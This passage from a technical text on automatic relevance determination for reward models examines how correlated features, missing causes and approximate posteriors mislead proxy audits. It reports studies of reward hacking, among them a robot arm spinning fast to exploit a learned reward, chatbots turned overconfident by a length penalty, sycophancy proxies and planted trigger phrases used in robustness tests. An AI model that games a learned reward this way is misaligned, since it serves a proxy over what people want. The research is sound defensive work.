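Proxies are correlated with what people want, but the worked examples of linear ARD so far assumed independent features. When two features are correlated, a reward model can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of fit, and ARD may keep the wrong one. The linear model, again with 400 pairs and a noise level of 1, shows how easily this happens.

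### Two features that always coincide

Suppose that in every pair the more thorough answer is also the longer one, by the same number of standard deviations. Thoroughness and length then have identical columns in the table of feature differences. If $d$ is that column and $v_T$ and $v_L$ are the two prior variances, the covariance of the margins is

$$C = \sigma^2 I + (v_T + v_L)\, d d^\top$$

The evidence depends on the prior variances only through their sum. If the estimated effect of the shared column is 0.20, the evidence is highest when that sum is 0.0375. Any split of the sum between thoroughness and length gives the same evidence, even if one of them gets all of it. The weights split in the same proportion and always add up to 0.1875.

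All these models make the same predictions for every pair in the dataset, but they reward padding differently. Making an answer one unit longer without making it more thorough raises the reward by 0.1875 if length has all the variance, by about 0.094 if the variance is split evenly, and by nothing if thoroughness has it all.

How the weight is split between two identical features depends on which algorithm the software uses. MacKay's update, started from equal variances, keeps both features and gives them equal weights. Faul and Tipping's formula, applied to one feature at a time, keeps whichever feature it reaches first. Once that feature has its best variance, $Q^2$ for the duplicate equals $S$, so the duplicate gets infinite precision. A Gaussian process has the same ambiguity, because for identical inputs the ARD kernel depends only on the sum of $1/\ell_T^2$ and $1/\ell_L^2$.

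### A correlation of 0.9

Exact duplicates are rare, and *Reward Bias Substitution* excludes them by assumption. Strong correlations are a more realistic problem. If two features have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of each weight is

$$s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1 - \rho^2)}}$$

With 400 pairs and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.115, which is 2.3 times the 0.05 for independent features. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,100 pairs.

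Suppose people respond strongly to thoroughness, with a weight of 0.80, and slightly to length itself, with a weight of 0.10. ARD keeps a feature only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero, so it would keep length in about 84% of datasets if the two features were independent, but in only about 48% given their correlation here. When ARD prunes length, the weight on thoroughness rises to about 0.89, which accounts for most of length's effect. The variance of the prediction error grows by only about 0.2%, so an accuracy test would not reveal the omission.

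Now suppose people respond only to thoroughness, with a weight of 0.20. In about 19% of datasets, length alone would still predict the margins better than thoroughness alone. A search that starts with the best single feature would then add length first, and thoroughness might improve the fit too little to be added afterwards. With 4,000 pairs, length would be the better predictor in only about 0.2% of datasets. These figures assume exact calculations. A mean-field approximation, which ignores the dependence between the two weights, can change which feature remains in the model.

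### A cause missing from the list

More data doesn't help if the feature people respond to is missing from the list. Suppose people respond to thoroughness with a weight of 0.5, and the list includes length but not thoroughness. If length has a correlation of 0.6 with thoroughness and no effect of its own, its expected weight is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

The part of thoroughness that length can't predict acts as extra noise, which raises the standard error slightly, to 0.054. The estimate for length is therefore about 5.6 standard errors from zero, more than twice as far as in the original example, where people did respond to length. Automatic relevance determination keeps length, with a prior variance of about 0.087. With 40,000 pairs, the estimate would be about 56 standard errors from zero.

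A missing cause can also hide a real effect. If people dislike extra length in itself, with a weight of −0.3, this cancels the positive weight that length gets from its correlation with the missing cause. The expected estimate for length is then zero, and ARD prunes it in about 68% of datasets.

ARD can prune a proxy that influenced people's choices, because a correlated feature receives its weight or the effect of a cause missing from the model cancels it. It can also keep a proxy that nobody responded to. The scores still describe the linear ARD model, but they can mislead an analyst about what people responded to. They can also mislead an analyst about a separate neural network, which may have learned a different one of the many reward functions that fit the data about equally well.

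### Causal confusion in robot rewards

Causal confusion occurs when a model comes to depend on spurious correlations in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when the model is learning a reward. Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of reward confusion in 2022, using neural reward models and simulated preferences. They showed that accurate reward models could produce useless robots, and they also varied what the models could observe.

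In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. High speeds went with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the model learned to predict slightly more reward for higher speeds. The robot then folded its arm and spun very fast. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's behaviour, which was worse the more of these inputs remained.

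Like the rare refusals in the earlier linear example, a feature of this kind could easily have a low relevance score. The robot reached speeds far outside the range of the training data, where even a small weight produces a large reward.

In the feeding task, reward learning failed when a cause was missing. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time with every relevant feature available, but only 4.0% of the time when Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food. The reward model had given more weight to one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

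The feeding robot also moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, and removing irrelevant inputs did not fix this. The true reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but the model had learned the wrong function of that position. A high relevance score for that input would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the error.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

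Developers who find a proxy can try to remove its effect from the reward. Deleting its column from a linear model and refitting shifts some of its weight to correlated features, as when the weight on thoroughness rose from 0.80 to 0.89. *Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, examines a further effect that appears only when a chatbot trains on the corrected reward, where optimisation can push the chatbot towards another proxy.

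The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a strong public reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and trained four chatbots at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the chatbot | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
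| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

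This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. Shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave out useful reasoning, which would be an effect of brevity rather than of a new proxy. The experiment covers only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts.

The mathematical argument is more general. Suppose length, confidence and quality each have a standard deviation of 1 in the original chatbot's answers and follow a joint normal distribution. The learned reward is the sum of all three, but people want only quality. With $\beta$ as the strength of optimisation, removing length from the reward changes the average confidence and quality of the trained chatbot's answers by

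$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta\, r_{LC}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\beta\, r_{LQ}$$

where $r_{LC}$ and $r_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and quality. If shorter answers tend to be more confident, with $r_{LC} = -0.5$, confidence rises by half a standard deviation at $\beta = 1$. If longer answers tend to be better, with $r_{LQ} = 0.5$, quality falls by the same amount.

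These correlations are properties of the chatbot that is about to be trained, so a test on a fixed set of answers from other sources can't reveal them, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The researchers prove this by constructing four chatbots for which the same correction has four different outcomes, while every score on the fixed set is the same for all four. Their definition of substitution is rather broad, since it counts any change in the average of another unwanted feature, including a fall.

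They also re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward against length and subtracts the curve from the reward. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length over all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. ARD fitted to pairs avoids this particular problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

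### Length and sycophancy

Some proxies are hard to separate even inside the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes answers that exploit a preference for length and answers that exploit a preference for agreement as lying in "nearly identical regions" of a reward model's representation space. It attributes this finding to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), where a detector trained on either kind of exploit also recognised the other, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It would be hard to tell the two proxies apart by applying ARD to the coordinates of such a representation. ARD could still separate them using named columns for length and agreement, provided that the two vary independently in the data.

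The correlation between length and sycophancy can change sign. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that longer answers tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of +0.18 over 1,200 answers. The correlation was +0.55 for prompts that appealed to authority but −0.16 for prompts that sought praise, where the most flattering answers were short and effusive.

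An analyst who left agreement off the list of features could find that length has a positive weight on one set of prompts and a negative weight on another, even if people responded only to agreement. *The Granularity Gap* can't establish whether its language-model judges rewarded length or whether flattery takes more words, and it recommends a study that holds length fixed.

### Pairs that vary one feature at a time

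Varying one feature while holding the others fixed breaks the correlation between them. If 100 pairs whose answers differ only in length, by one standard deviation, are added to the original 400, and the correlation in the original data is 0.9, the standard error for length falls from 0.115 to 0.075. Adding 100 ordinary pairs would reduce it only to 0.103. Each designed pair provides about as much information about the effect of length as five ordinary ones.

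Designed pairs also solve the problem of a missing cause, because a cause that doesn't differ between the two answers can't influence the choice. But the analyst has to fit the designed pairs separately from the old ones. In the example where length stood in for unmeasured thoroughness, pooling 100 designed pairs with the 400 old ones would reduce length's expected weight only from 0.30 to 0.24. Fitting the designed pairs alone would give the correct expected weight of zero.

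Such pairs are easier to make in some settings than in others. Ngui and colleagues could move a laptop away from a cup, but shortening a text usually changes its content. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider it too hard, for example, to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise equivalent one of length 50, so in *Beyond Reward Hacking* they use a statistical condition instead. They group answers by length, or by another suspected proxy, and penalise the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups.

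Wang and colleagues tested this by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and in the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a chatbot on each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%. A version that compared preferred answers only with each other, and rejected answers only with each other, reduced it to 19.8%.

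The correlation between the phrase and quality probably explains the gap between the two versions. Most answers with the phrase were good, so even a perfect reward model that ignored the phrase would give them higher scores on average. The first version penalises that model, while the second mostly does not. Requiring scores to be unrelated to length would also penalise a perfect model if better answers really are longer.

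### Splitting the representation

These methods require someone to name the proxy in advance. CausalRM, introduced in January 2026 by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to avoid this by splitting the language model's representation $h$ into two noisy codes. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the first code, $z^c$, which is meant to hold the causes of people's preferences. The second code, $z^{nc}$, is meant to hold everything else. The network minimises

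$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{KL}(z^{nc}) + \lambda_3 \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The KL terms limit how much information each code can hold, as in InfoRM. $\hat h$ is the representation reconstructed from both codes, so information that one code drops has to be in the other. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second predictor that predicts people's choices from $z^{nc}$ alone. That predictor is trained to minimise this loss and the rest of the network to maximise it, so training removes from $z^{nc}$ whatever helps predict the choices.

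Like InfoRM's bottleneck, this approach separates predictive from unpredictive information, rather than causes from proxies. If length helps predict the choices, training should push it out of $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction term then favours storing it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted proxy. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had this opening, it was the preferred one 94% of the time, so ARD would have kept the opening as a feature. In the test data, the researchers added it to preferred and rejected answers alike with probability 0.3. The table gives the loss of accuracy compared with training on clean data.

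| Reward model | Loss on similar questions | Loss on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.4 points | 5.8 points |
| InfoRM | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

InfoRM, which has a single noisy code, achieves about three quarters of the improvement on similar questions. Restricting information therefore seems to matter more than separating it into two codes.

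In another test, Yang and colleagues sorted preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the average rewards. CausalRM's averages hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other models gave longer solutions noticeably lower rewards. But the test compared solutions to different problems, so it doesn't show how CausalRM would treat a short and a long solution to the same problem.

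After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the chatbot correctly answered 74.0% of questions similar to its training data when trained with CausalRM, and 67.8% when trained with the ordinary reward model. Training with InfoRM reduced its accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%. Miao and colleagues had found that InfoRM made optimisation safer, so its benefits apparently depend on the task or the settings.

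### The part of length that is informative

Longer answers often contain more useful information, which is a good reason not to remove every effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness that don't depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* accepts this argument and concludes that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real informativeness. It also cites work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections for length, both of which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

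If ARD keeps length, the weight on length may partly reflect information that no other column measures, and deleting the column would lose that information. One way to check is to add a column for information and refit. If people respond only to the information, a perfect measure of it should reduce the expected weight on length to zero.

Real measures are imperfect, so suppose the analyst in the missing-cause example adds a measure of thoroughness that has a correlation of 0.8 with actual thoroughness and errors unrelated to length. The expected weight on length falls from 0.30 to 0.14. With 400 pairs, that is still about 2.4 standard errors from zero, so ARD would usually keep length. The analyst might then conclude from the remaining weight that people prefer long answers, although nobody in the example responded to length.

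## How approximate posteriors change which features are switched off

ARD uses the posterior distribution of a feature's weight to decide whether to keep the feature. For a linear reward model with a few dozen features, a computer can find that posterior exactly or almost exactly. Larger models need an approximation, and two approximations can switch off different features on the same data.

### The posterior variance inside the score

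With a flat hyperprior, the standard update from earlier sets a weight's prior variance $v = 1/\alpha$ to $\mu^2 + \Sigma$, its squared posterior mean plus its posterior variance. The update includes $\Sigma$ because a weight with a posterior mean near zero may still be large if its posterior variance is high. An approximation that understates $\Sigma$ therefore lowers $v$.

Mean-field inference understates a weight's posterior variance whenever the weights depend on each other. If the exact posterior is normal, the mean-field approximation gets the means right, but its variance for each weight is the variance that would remain if all the other weights were known. For two weights with posterior correlation $r$, that is $1 - r^2$ times the true variance. At a correlation of −0.9, which is typical when two features nearly coincide, the factor is 0.19.

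Suppose a weight has a posterior mean of 0.1 and a true posterior variance of 0.04, and its prior variance is currently 0.05. The exact update gives $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, so the prior variance stays the same and ARD keeps the feature. Mean-field inference gives a posterior variance of 0.0076, so the update gives 0.0176. The narrower prior pulls the mean towards zero, which lowers the next update. If the other weight's prior stays fixed, the next three values are 0.0076, 0.0044 and 0.0031, and ARD eventually switches the feature off. MacKay's update, which usually converges faster, would reach 0.012 in the first round.

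The same algebra shows how much stricter the test becomes. Let $\hat w$ be the estimate, $s$ its standard error and $\rho$ the correlation between the two features, and suppose that the other feature has a wide prior. The updates settle where

$$\text{exact: } v + s^2 = \hat w^2, \qquad \text{mean-field: } (v + s^2)^2 = \hat w^2\big(v + (1 - \rho^2)s^2\big)$$

The exact equation has a positive solution when the estimate is more than one standard error from zero. With $\rho = 0.9$, the mean-field equation has a positive solution only when the estimate is at least 1.8 standard errors from zero. With $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is about 1.15 standard errors.

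In the earlier example with 400 pairs, people responded strongly to thoroughness and slightly to length, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. Exact ARD kept length in about 48% of datasets, while mean-field ARD would keep it in about 18%. The stricter test has some benefit, because it would keep about 7% of irrelevant features that are this strongly correlated with another feature, instead of 32%. But proxies are correlated with what people want, so they are among the features that mean-field inference is most likely to switch off even when people respond to them.

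Mean-field inference also understates the uncertainty about how padding affects reward. Suppose that the weights on thoroughness and length each have a true posterior variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.9. For an answer that is one unit longer but no more thorough, the true variance of the added reward is 1, but mean-field inference gives 0.19. For an answer that is one unit longer and one unit more thorough, the true variance is 0.2, and mean-field inference gives 0.38. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) cites a general result for linear regression that mean-field inference overestimates the uncertainty for inputs that resemble the training data and underestimates it in other directions.

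### Hidden units that return to the prior

In neural networks, mean-field inference can get the means wrong as well. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted a network with 50 hidden units to the Boston house-price data. For 39 of the units, the posterior over the output weight was concentrated near zero, and the posterior over the incoming weights had returned to the prior. During training, the fit to the training data improved and then got worse, which is a sign of underfitting.

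To test whether a poor search had caused this, Trippe and Turner also simulated data from a network with known weights and started the approximation at those weights, with very little uncertainty. The approximation still switched off many units, though fewer as they increased the data from 5 observations to 25 and then 100. With so few observations, the exact posterior would be wide for most of the output weights, whereas the approximation was tightly concentrated at zero for them.

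This happens because the objective increases with fit and subtracts a KL term for every weight that moves away from its prior. Once a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the fit, so they can return to the prior and their KL terms fall to zero. Suppose the priors are standard normal and a unit has 13 inputs and a bias, which gives it 14 incoming weights. If each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their KL terms total about 11.5. Fixing the output weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a KL term of only about 4.1. Switching the unit off therefore reduces the total KL by about 7, plus the output weight's previous KL term, and this increases the objective unless the unit improves the fit by more than that.

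Trippe and Turner tested a more flexible approximation that represents the dependence between weights within each layer. It predicted worse than mean-field inference on all six of their datasets, though only slightly on one. They could not use the same noise-reduction technique when training it, which may explain part of the gap. A simpler approximation with fixed variances, which cannot prune units, gave the best predictions most consistently.

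*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proves that, assuming outputs centred on zero, the mean prediction of a mean-field network with one hidden layer goes to zero as the number of hidden units grows, whatever the data. The exact posterior instead approaches a Gaussian process that fits the data.

Their proof starts from the fact that a posterior equal to the prior has a KL term of zero and fits equally well at every width. The best approximation must score at least as high, and there is a limit to how good a fit can be, so its KL term cannot exceed some fixed budget. For $K$ hidden units, let $\mu_k$ be the mean of unit $k$'s output weight and $h_k$ the unit's average activation. The mean prediction $\bar f$ satisfies

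$$|\bar f(x)| \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \mu_k^2}\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k h_k(x)^2}$$

The prior on the output weights narrows as the network widens, so the budget limits the first factor to a constant divided by $\sqrt K$. The second factor cannot grow to compensate, because the average activations are zero under the prior and moving them away from zero also uses up the budget. The theorem covers one S-shaped activation function. In experiments with up to 32,000 units, the mean prediction moved towards zero as the theorem predicts, and networks with two other common activation functions behaved similarly.

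In October 2026, Zhang and Randrianarisoa gave an exact result for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, then in every best mean-field approximation the weights of all hidden units, except at most one, return to the prior mean of zero. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and dividing that sum among several units is penalized more than assigning it to one.

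Above a certain width, even the last unit goes. With $n$ observations, $d$ inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and least-squares weights $\hat w$, this is certain when the number of units exceeds

$$\frac{n^2 \lVert \hat w \rVert^2}{\sigma^4 d}$$

In the original example, which had 400 pairs, independent features and estimates of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.03, the limit is about 36,300 units. With the same estimates from 40 pairs, it is about 360.

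Zhang and Randrianarisoa also studied tempering, which multiplies the KL term by a temperature $T$ below 1. In a network with a million units, the 400-pair example would need a temperature below about 0.19 for the mean prediction to move away from zero. If $T$ scales as $1/\sqrt{K}$, a suitable constant recovers the exact posterior's mean prediction, but the variance stays at its prior value. If $T$ scales as $1/K$, a suitable constant recovers the exact posterior's variance, but the mean becomes the unshrunk least-squares prediction. No schedule of this form recovers both, so tempering can restore a network's fit to its data and still leave its uncertainty estimates unreliable.

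### Variational dropout

Variational dropout, a popular way of making networks sparse, may owe some of its success to the same fault. It multiplies each weight by random noise, learns how much noise to use, and deletes weights that are small relative to their noise. In a 2017 experiment by Molchanov and colleagues, many of the learned dropout probabilities drifted to 1. Molchanov and colleagues described this as sparsity, but Trippe and Turner suspect over-pruning.

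Another problem is that the method's usual prior is proportional to $1/|w|$, like the flat limit of ARD, so the area under it near zero is infinite. Unless the data completely rule out a weight of zero, the area is still infinite after multiplying by the likelihood. The exact posterior is then not a proper probability distribution, so the method has no valid posterior to approximate.

The deleted weights are often not needed for prediction. In another experiment that Trippe and Turner cite, Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights from a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. When variational dropout gives a wrong result for a reward model, it is more likely to hide a useful feature than to keep a useless one.

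### From hidden units to inputs

All of these results are about hidden units or individual weights, so any conclusion about inputs is an inference. Over-pruning does not by itself mean that ARD will switch off an input, because a network that has lost 39 of its 50 units may still use all 13 inputs through the other 11.

Pruning hidden units could plausibly have the opposite effect and slow the removal of useless inputs. In a network with ARD, each round sets an input's relevance score, its prior variance $v$, to the average of $\mu^2 + \Sigma$ over the weights that connect the input to the hidden units. A weight into a pruned unit stays at the prior, with mean zero and variance $v$, so it contributes exactly $v$ to the average. If every unit is pruned, the scores never change. With 39 of 50 units pruned, a useless input keeps at least 78% of its score in each round, and reducing the score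 from 1 to 0.01 takes at least 19 rounds. Anyone who stopped early, as Simpson and Gurevych did after 25 steps with their persuasiveness model, could mistake a useless input for a relevant one.

Correlated inputs have the opposite effect, because mean-field inference understates the variance of their weights. It is unclear which effect is usually larger in a network. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the inputs that ARD keeps under sampling and under mean-field inference.

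The closest studies use expectation propagation, which replaces each observation's likelihood with a normal curve and refines the curves one at a time. Jylänki and colleagues compared a network fitted this way with one that had ARD priors and was fitted by sampling. They mainly compared predictions, though, and two posteriors can predict equally well while ranking the inputs differently. On brain scans of people exposed to natural sights and sounds, ARD with expectation propagation found all the most informative regions that sampling found, but it reduced them to small spots and dropped some relevant features. The choice of prior may have contributed to this difference.

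### Features deleted too early

Even with an exact posterior, the search for the best precisions can stop at a poor solution. If a feature's prior variance $v$ is zero, its posterior mean and variance are also zero, so the update $\mu^2 + \Sigma$ returns zero again. *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination* (Wipf and Nagarajan, 2007) notes that both this update and MacKay's stop at such a point whether or not it is a good solution. If thoroughness is deleted while length temporarily accounts for its effect, thoroughness cannot return. Faul and Tipping's method reconsiders deleted features, but it changes one precision at a time, and Wipf and Nagarajan say this can make it more likely to get stuck when there are more features than observations.

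They propose a method that reconsiders every feature in every round. For a linear reward model with margins $m_i$ and feature differences $d_{ij}$, each round minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(m_i - \sum_j w_j d_{ij}\Big)^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_j \sqrt{z_j}\,|w_j|$$

The first round sets every $z_j$ to 1, which gives the lasso, which penalizes every weight equally. The algorithm then sets $v_j = |w_j|/\sqrt{z_j}$ and computes new penalties $z_j = d_j^\top C^{-1} d_j$, where $d_j$ is feature $j$'s column and $C$ is the covariance of the margins under the new prior variances.

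In the 400-pair example, $\sqrt{z_j}$ settles at 1.25 for correctness, 5 for length and 20 for emoji count. Each weight is its estimate minus $\sqrt{z_j}/400$, or zero if the result is negative. The weights are 0.797 for correctness and 0.1875 for length, the same as the earlier posterior means. The weight on emoji count is 0.0275 after the first round, 0.0156 after the second and zero after the third. ARD is thus equivalent to a lasso that penalises weak features much more than strong ones.

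Wipf and Nagarajan prove that their method converges to a local optimum or, rarely, a saddle point, so it can still miss the best solution. The risk is greatest for proxies and the features they accompany, because there is only one optimum when features are uncorrelated. A bad local optimum can switch off a feature that people responded to and keep its proxy instead, producing both a false negative and a false positive.

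### More precisions than the data can support

The evidence can favour the wrong features when there are many precisions to choose. *Predictive Automatic Relevance Determination by Expectation Propagation* (Qi, Minka and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with two features, either of which separates two classes perfectly. Using both features gives a sensible boundary halfway between the extremes. But the evidence is higher for a model that uses only one, because the second feature adds flexibility without improving the fit. The one-feature model is more fragile, because it fails whenever that feature is misleading.

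To avoid this, Qi and colleagues let ARD run and then choose, from the models it passed through, the one with the lowest estimated leave-one-out error, which is the error on each observation when the model is fitted to the others. Expectation propagation already removes each observation's curve from the posterior temporarily, so it provides this estimate without extra computation. They tested both criteria on gene measurements from cancer studies, using 100 random splits of each dataset.

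| Dataset and criterion | Genes kept | Average test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, highest evidence | 2.8 of 7,129 | 3.86 of 36 |
| Leukaemia, lowest estimated error | 514 of 7,129 | 2.80 of 36 |
| Colon cancer, highest evidence | 7.9 of 2,000 | 2.54 of 12 |
| Colon cancer, lowest estimated error | 157 of 2,000 | 1.63 of 12 |

Maximizing the evidence left too few genes to predict well. The same problem appeared in a simulation with 30 training examples and 200 features, ten of them relevant. In a typical run, the evidence kept rising while the test error first fell and then rose, and ARD ended with fewer than ten features.

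These results differ from those under the lenient threshold of one standard error, where linear ARD keeps 32% of irrelevant features, because the amount of data is different. With 36 patients and 7,129 genes, two or three genes can separate the training patients perfectly, leaving nothing for the other genes to explain. With many observations, noise always leaves some variation unexplained, and some irrelevant features will fit it by chance. *Sparse methods for automatic relevance determination* (Rudy and Sapsis, 2021) shows analytically that ARD needs extra regularisation or a threshold to produce sparse results, which matches the lenient case.

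An audit of a reward model with 84 features and 40,000 comparisons is therefore more likely to keep unused features than to switch off useful ones. Simpson and Gurevych's model has nearly three lengthscales per training pair, so it is closer to the gene studies, where ARD switched off useful features.

### Where the Laplace approximation works

For linear reward models fitted to choices, the Laplace approximation often leads to the same pruning decision as an exact calculation. In the example where one answer in each of 400 pairs is long, exact ARD keeps length if the long answer wins at least 211 times or at most 189. The Laplace approximation gives the same limits because the decision depends only on the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood at zero, and the approximation captures both correctly.

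Automatic relevance determination can keep a feature that raters don't use if the feature is rare and its record is one-sided. Suppose that four pairs each contain exactly one refusal, and the refusal loses all four. The exact evidence rises from 1/16 towards 1/2 as the prior widens, so the best prior variance is infinite. The Laplace approximation to the evidence peaks at a prior variance of about 165. Both would give refusal a very high relevance score based on four comparisons, so the approximation only slightly reduces the risk of keeping an unused feature. Raters who didn't care about refusals would produce a four-to-nothing split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

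Qi and colleagues criticised the Laplace approximation for replacing the posterior mean with the posterior's peak, and generally found expectation propagation more accurate. But the difference was small on breast cancer data, where they used ARD to select training examples instead of features. The Laplace version kept 3.1 examples and had an error rate of 27.9%, while expectation propagation kept 3.8 and had an error rate of 27.8%.

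The best case for the Laplace approximation in neural networks comes from models that keep the inputs apart. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, give each input its own small network and add up the outputs:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D)$$

Each input's network has its own precision, which training adjusts to increase a Laplace estimate of the evidence. A large precision flattens the whole curve for that input, so the model no longer relies on an input once it is pruned. On simulated data where one of four inputs had no effect, the method correctly gave that input a flat curve, while an ordinary additive network fitted noise. Across 14 standard datasets, the method predicted unseen data better than the ordinary network on 13 and equally well on the other.

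Bouchiat and colleagues also tried mean-field inference on the same kind of model. It needed a lot of manual tuning and tended to severely underfit either the curves or the uncertainty. This is direct evidence that the choice of approximation matters for networks with named inputs, although they did not report how many inputs were wrongly pruned.

Their approximation shares one weakness with mean-field inference. It treats the networks for different inputs as independent, so that shifts in one curve do not inflate the error bars on another. The posterior variances in its relevance scores therefore leave out the uncertainty that correlated inputs create.

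Bouchiat and colleagues' model of deaths in intensive care had two correlated inputs, blood bicarbonate and the anion gap. The anion gap is the sodium level minus the sum of the chloride and bicarbonate levels. Low bicarbonate is a sign of a dangerous build-up of acid, but the model pruned bicarbonate and used the anion gap instead. When they removed the anion gap and retrained the model, it predicted higher risk at low bicarbonate levels. A Gaussian process with a similar additive structure had kept both inputs. The first model ignored bicarbonate, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that bicarbonate is unrelated to risk.

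### Uncertainty without relevance in large reward models

For reward models built from language models, researchers usually apply the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a large matrix of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 32,768 weights instead of about 4.2 million, which makes a posterior over them much easier to compute.

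The Bayesian reward model mentioned earlier, which becomes less certain away from its training data, works this way. It has no relevance score for length or tone because its priors apply to adapter weights, each of which can affect how the model responds to many properties of an answer. Giving every adapter weight its own precision would not help, because the pruned weights would not correspond to named features.

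The posterior can still provide an error bar for a particular feature if someone supplies two versions of an answer that differ in that feature. Let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the adapter weights, and $S$ the approximate posterior covariance of those weights. The variance of the difference in reward is then approximately

$$(g_1 - g_0)^\top S\, (g_1 - g_0)$$

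If the two versions are similar, the errors in their rewards largely cancel in the difference. For example, if each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.32. This error bar can be too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty that the approximation represents.

### Checking the approximation

Mean-field inference is unnecessary for a table of 84 features, because a linear model's full posterior covariance is an 84-by-84 matrix, which a computer can calculate in a fraction of a second. When the data are choices, the Laplace approximation supplies this matrix. An analyst who already has a mean-field fit can divide each reported variance by the corresponding exact one. A ratio near 1 means the approximation had little effect on that feature's score, while a ratio near 0.2 is a reason to refit before concluding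 the feature is irrelevant.

Restarting the search reveals some bad local optima. Cai recommends comparing the evidence across restarts and treating a wide spread as a warning. Even when the spread is narrow, the feature scores need comparing too, because solutions with almost the same evidence can rank the features differently, as in the example where thoroughness and length coincided exactly.

Dummy features help set a cutoff, but independent ones cannot reveal the main fault of mean-field inference, because that fault is harmless when a feature is unrelated to the others. Cai describes a better alternative called knockoffs, which are synthetic variables that copy the correlations among the real inputs but add no information about the output beyond what those inputs provide.

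Refitting the model with several different weights on the KL term shows whether that term causes the pruning. If a feature returns when the weight is halved, its absence at full weight is weak evidence that people ignored it. BNRM, which uses Weibull posteriors, already scales down its KL terms, so raising their weight would be more informative for that model.

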